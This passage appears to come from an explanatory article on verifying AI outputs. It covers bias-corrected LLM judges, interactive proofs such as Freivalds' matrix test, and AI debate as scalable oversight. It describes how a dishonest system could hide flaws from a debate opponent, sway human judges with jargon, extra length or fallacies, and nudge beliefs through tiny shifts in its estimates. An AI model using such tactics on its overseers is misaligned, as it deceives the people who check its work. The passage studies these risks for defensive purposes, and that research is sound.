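The hospital may also want to know what share of all reports is right. An LLM judge can label thousands of reports cheaply but with some bias, while specialists can label only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the idea is to accept that the judge is biased, measure the bias on a small set of human labels, and correct for it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the simplest formula:

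corrected share = judge's share on unreviewed reports − (judge's share on reviewed reports − specialists' share on reviewed reports)

Suppose a group of hospitals has 2,000 reports, and specialists review a random 200. They find 160 right (80%), while the judge passes 168 of the same reports (84%), so the judge is 4 points too generous. On the other 1,800 reports, the judge passes 85%. The corrected share is 85 − 4 = 81%. If the judge's 168 passes include 12 wrong reports, the margins of error are as follows:

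| Method | Share right | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 85% | ±1.6 points |
| Specialists alone | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| Judge corrected by specialists | 81% | ±4.2 points |

The judge's own figure has the smallest margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias. The corrected figure is more precise than the specialists' figure because it also uses the judge's labels on the other 1,800 reports.

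How much they add depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the specialists'. Let ρ be the correlation between the two, n the number of reviewed reports and N the total. In a refined version that gives weaker judges less weight, the reviews are worth as much as this many without a judge:

effective reviews = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N)]

In the example, the judge's ρ² is about 0.54, so the 200 reviews are worth about 390. The officer's check of links and formatting, with its pass rates of 98% and 90%, has a ρ² of only 0.03. Using that check instead of the judge would make the 200 reviews worth about 205. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge that scores below 0.2.

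Arawjo also recommends having humans label at least 30 randomly chosen examples for each version or group in a comparison. Developers should tune the judge on other examples, because tuning it on these would make it look less biased than it is. In the essay study, the corrected analysis found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of 30 essays per topic, and 3.7% of them produced a false finding that a researcher would have reported. The uncorrected scores produced the false finding every time.

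*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) connects the method to older work on surrogates in medicine and economics, in which researchers measured an easily observed outcome for everyone and the outcome of interest for some. Dean and colleagues' correction of heart failure predictions followed the same principle. In large samples, the paper's version of the method never does worse than using the reviewers' labels alone. It requires the reviewed and unreviewed cases to come from the same population, so last year's reviews cannot safely correct the judge's labels on a new version of the system.

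The correction applies to averages. The hospital group can use it to estimate that about 19% of its reports are wrong, but not to determine whether the report an officer is reviewing is one of them.

### When nobody can settle the answer

All of these methods need some cases in which people know the right answer. Sometimes people learn the answer only later, as with the hospital's emergency admissions. The hospital can record the check results now and compare them with the outcomes later, though the supplier may have replaced the system by then. Testing a check is harder when even the best available reviewers cannot settle the claim.

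Prediction-powered inference then estimates only what the reviewers would say. If the specialists and the judge all overlook the missing comparison between pumps A and B, the measured bias is zero, so the correction changes nothing. Arawjo notes that averaging labels from several independent reviewers can improve them, but that the method cannot make reviewers agree when they don't.

Statisticians can also compare several imperfect checks. If the checks' mistakes are unrelated, how often they disagree can be used to estimate each one's error rate without knowing any right answers. But LLM judges often make the same mistakes, as Iyengar found on maths problems, and without the right answers, a shared mistake can't be distinguished from agreement on a right answer.

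Researchers can also plant errors, as Huang and colleagues did in AI-written reports, and count how many a check catches. This gives a detection rate without anyone having to settle the difficult claims. But the rate covers only the kinds of error the researchers planted, and a system's own mistakes may be subtler.

Sometimes a company can at least set limits on the judge's error. In Schultzberg's example of the reversed result, suppose the company does not know how the judge's accuracy differs between versions but is confident that neither sensitivity nor specificity differs by more than 3 points. Then

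true effect lies between (measured effect − 3) ÷ 0.85 and (measured effect + 3) ÷ 0.85

A measured loss of 0.25 points is compatible with anything from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 3.2, so the company cannot tell from the eval which version is better. A measured gain of 5 points would mean a true gain of at least 2.4. The company can infer the direction of the true effect only if the measured effect is larger than the assumed limit on the judge's error. Human labels on both versions would be the best evidence for that limit, but they are unavailable here, so the company has to justify it with other evidence or arguments.

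The hospital can also separate the parts of the target claim that people can settle from the parts they cannot. A specialist can establish whether any source compares the two pumps on low blood sugar and how large the difference was, which would catch the error in the officer's report. This may not settle which pump is the better buy, because specialists who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about how much extra money a lower risk is worth. More review will not resolve that disagreement, so the hospital has to decide how to weigh cost against safety before anyone can say whether a report that passed the check was right.

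## Checks whose error rate can be proved in advance

An error rate measured on last year's reports may not hold for next year's, because the supplier can change the system. For some claims, people can design a check that a false claim will probably fail whatever the system does, and they can calculate that probability before anyone has used the check.

Computer scientists have studied such checks since 1985 under the name of interactive proofs. A powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier does not trust the prover, but can ask questions and check the answers. A good set of rules for this exchange has two properties:

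- soundness, which means that if the statement is false, no prover can get it accepted except with a small probability;
- completeness, which means that if the statement is true, an honest prover can get it accepted with a high probability.

Soundness limits how often a check can pass a false claim. The purchasing officer's link check has no such limit, because a supplier can fix every link in a report and leave its false claims in place.

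### Testing a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose an AI system claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test of such claims in 1977. The verifier tosses a coin for each column of C to make a random list t of zeros and ones, calculates A(Bt) and Ct, and compares them. The two results always match if C is right, and differ with probability at least one half if C is wrong.

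For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system gives the last number as 51. Four lists are possible:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

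The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. Suppose C contains a wrong number, and the coin for its column is tossed last. In that number's row, changing the coin from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error. The gap cannot be zero for both values of the coin, so at least one of them exposes the error. A false product therefore passes one round at most half the time, and it passes five rounds with fresh coins at most (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of the time.

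For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, direct multiplication takes about two billion additions and multiplications, while five rounds of the test take about 30 million. The guarantee comes from the verifier's random choices, so it holds even for a system trained to pass the test. But the system must commit to C before it sees the random list t, or it could choose a wrong C that passes for that list.

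### One conflict in a schedule

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the same idea to a conference schedule. An AI system claims that its schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, then checks a random sample of them against the records.

Suppose the list has 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. Each draw misses the conflict 19 times in 20, so

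chance of missing the conflict in n draws = (19/20)ⁿ

With repeats allowed, the chance of missing the conflict is 5.1% after 58 random draws and 4.8% after 59. The organiser would do far better to go through the list once, which takes 20 checks and is certain to find the conflict. Sampling without repeats helps, but even 19 different checks leave a 5% chance of missing it. Spot checks are therefore weak when a single flaw matters. The arithmetic is the same as for an audit sample, but a hospital can tolerate a small share of wrong reports, whereas one conflict makes the claim of no conflicts false.

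Freivalds' test avoids this weakness because a single error makes many of its possible checks fail. If one number is wrong in a matrix with 20 rows and 20 columns, recalculating one number chosen at random has a 1 in 400 chance of exposing it, while running the test with a random list t has at least a 1 in 2 chance.

### Allowing for human mistakes

The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption, since a tired organiser may misread a timetable. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so

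chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. After each pass, the reviewer divides the score by this bound, which raises the score. The reviewer rejects the claim after any failure and accepts it when the score reaches 1 ÷ δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For a δ of 5%, the threshold is 20.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold, whatever strategy the AI system uses, even if it adapts its answers during the review. When the claim is false, the gain from a pass at most offsets the risk of losing everything, so the score does not rise on average. In the same way, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20.

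Their second bound concerns true claims. If an honest system gives an adequate answer with a probability of at least a each time, then over n checks

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

Each added check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes a true claim more likely to fail because of a mistake. The table shows this for Freivalds' test, assuming that the system always answers adequately and the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time.

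| Checks required | Highest chance of accepting a false product | Lowest chance of accepting a true product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

If the reviewer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a true one, five is the only number of checks that meets both limits. Zhang and colleagues also arrive at five, using slightly different assumptions that give chances of at most 3.3% and at least 91.1%.

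For the schedule, with 20 requirements and the same 98% reliability, the organiser needs 60 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a schedule without conflicts falls to 30%. In Zhang and colleagues' example, with 100 requirements and 90% reliability, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. If only a fifth of the organiser's questions are random draws and the rest follow up suspicious answers, the number rises to 1,663. Follow-up questions may well find real conflicts, but nobody can say in advance how often, so they add no guaranteed evidence.

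Small checks can still be better than one complete check if they are much easier to carry out. In another of Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a person who multiplies the matrices directly makes a mistake up to 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% target that five small checks meet. But this result depends on the mental load assumed for the direct method. Halving that load cuts the error rate to 3.4%, which meets the target.

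Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out these checks. An average from a study would not be enough, because the guarantee requires c to hold at every point in every possible exchange, including when a system presents accurate answers in a way that makes them hard to check.

Zhang and colleagues' simulations do not fill this gap, because they used no human reviewers. One language model defended an answer and another challenged it, without the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. For two pairs of models tested on difficult science questions, answers that the challenger accepted unchanged were right far more often than the rest (93.5% versus 51.1%, and 97.6% versus 62.8%). For a third pair, the difference was too small to be clear. On a harder set of questions, the challenger in one pair accepted 32% of wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of right ones, while another pair did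 much better. When the researchers told a model to defend wrong answers, the challenger accepted 6% to 9% of them.

The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If a supplier submits 14 different false claims and each has a 5% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 51%.

### Debate between AI systems

Most claims in a purchasing report depend on human judgement or documents, which the classical methods do not cover. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why. If a conclusion depends on thousands of separate judgements and any one could reverse it, a verifier has to check them all. The paper cites a proof that no interactive proof with a single prover can avoid this in general.

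Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the answers behind it are wrong. The AI system commits to all its answers, and the verifier then checks some at random. If more than 5% of the answers must be wrong to change the conclusion, 40 random checks have at least an 87% chance of finding an error whenever the conclusion is wrong. "Most of these trials favour pump A" might be robust, but a single wrong answer can change the conclusion "this schedule has no conflicts".

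Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second prover. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges between them. The judge does not have to find the flaw in a long argument, because the opponent has a reason to point it out.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes how this could work for a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The first system does the review and explains each step. When it excludes a study as flawed, it also predicts what share of human raters would agree, say 75%. The second system may challenge one step. If it challenges the exclusion, raters look at that study alone, and the first system wins if close to 75% of them agree that the study is flawed.

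Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest system can win a debate with a probability of at least 60%, whichever side it is on and whatever its opponent does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of a wrong verdict, but getting it below 5% takes roughly 70 independent debates. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the review, provided that small changes in those judgements cannot change the conclusion. Still, under the rules as they wrote them, one disputed step could require about 20 million judgements, because the proof was meant only to show that the number stays fixed.

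The proof also assumes that the systems can predict human judgements accurately, and that people could check the whole argument if they had enough time. If either assumption fails, a dishonest system may be able to make an argument whose flaw would take its opponent impossibly long to find. The theory also treats the raters' judgement as correct, so debate won't catch a flaw in a study that all the raters would overlook. Chen and colleagues add that debate requires the two systems to be equally able and one of them to be truthful, which training may not achieve.

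Experiments with human judges have mostly favoured debate over advice from a single AI system. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories that only the AI systems could read. They were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% with a debate. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Software marked which quotations came from the story, so the judges also had a reliable check on part of the evidence.

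*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about Covid, reports that judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

Gains were smaller when the debaters had no private source text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. A single adviser made no significant difference. Weighting several people's votes by their confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less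 accurate.

Debaters can also influence judges without better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an emphasis on early information. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only debates in which the tactics swayed at least one AI judge, so the average tactic may have less effect, although a system trained to win debates would also learn to use the tactics that work.

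*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) raises an objection that applies even when the verdict is right. Suppose a system has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but also forms a view of the owner that the system chose to encourage.

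Holland and colleagues show mathematically that, in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' form of debate, a system can shift each of its probability estimates by an amount too small to affect its chance of winning. Over many rounds, these shifts can reveal a lot about a hidden question. Letting the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds makes this strategy harder, but it gives the verifier more work and does not rule out every version of the strategy. The result concerns the information in the transcript, and the researchers did not test whether that information changes what people believe.

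### How much of the pump report qualifies

This kind of guarantee requires a claim that is either true or false and that people can break into checks they can carry out. Parts of the pump report meet both conditions, but the recommendation does not.

| Claim | Definite truth value? | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cost table adds up | Yes | Redo the sums |
| A quotation appears in the cited source | Yes | Find it in the source |
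| At least one of the forty sources compares pumps A and B on low blood sugar | Yes | Ask the system to name one, and read it |
| The report leaves out no relevant trial | Only if the hospital specifies where to search and which trials count | Go through every search result |
| The cited trials are sound | Only where specialists agree on what counts as a serious flaw | Ask specialists about each trial, or only about disputed points in a debate |
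| Pump A is the better buy | Not until the hospital decides how to weigh cost against safety | No complete list of checks |

Software can handle the first two rows, as a proof checker handles a formal proof, but neither would reveal the mistake in the report. The third row would, because the system has to support its claim that a comparison exists by naming a source that contains one. A specialist needs to read only that source. If the system named the main trial, the specialist would see that the trial compared pump A with injections. Random spot checks would be a poor substitute, since most of the forty sources could be accurate and relevant while the one that matters was missing.

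A pass on the third row would show only that a comparison exists, and the comparison might favour pump B. An omitted trial is harder to catch because the hospital has no full list of trials to sample at random. The hospital could make the claim checkable by narrowing it to all trials in a named registry that meet written criteria, but a trial outside the registry could still change the recommendation.

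Even if the hospital decided how much extra it would pay for fewer dangerous episodes, the recommendation would still include a prediction about the hospital's own patients over the next few years. The officer can't test that prediction by questioning the system before she signs the contract.
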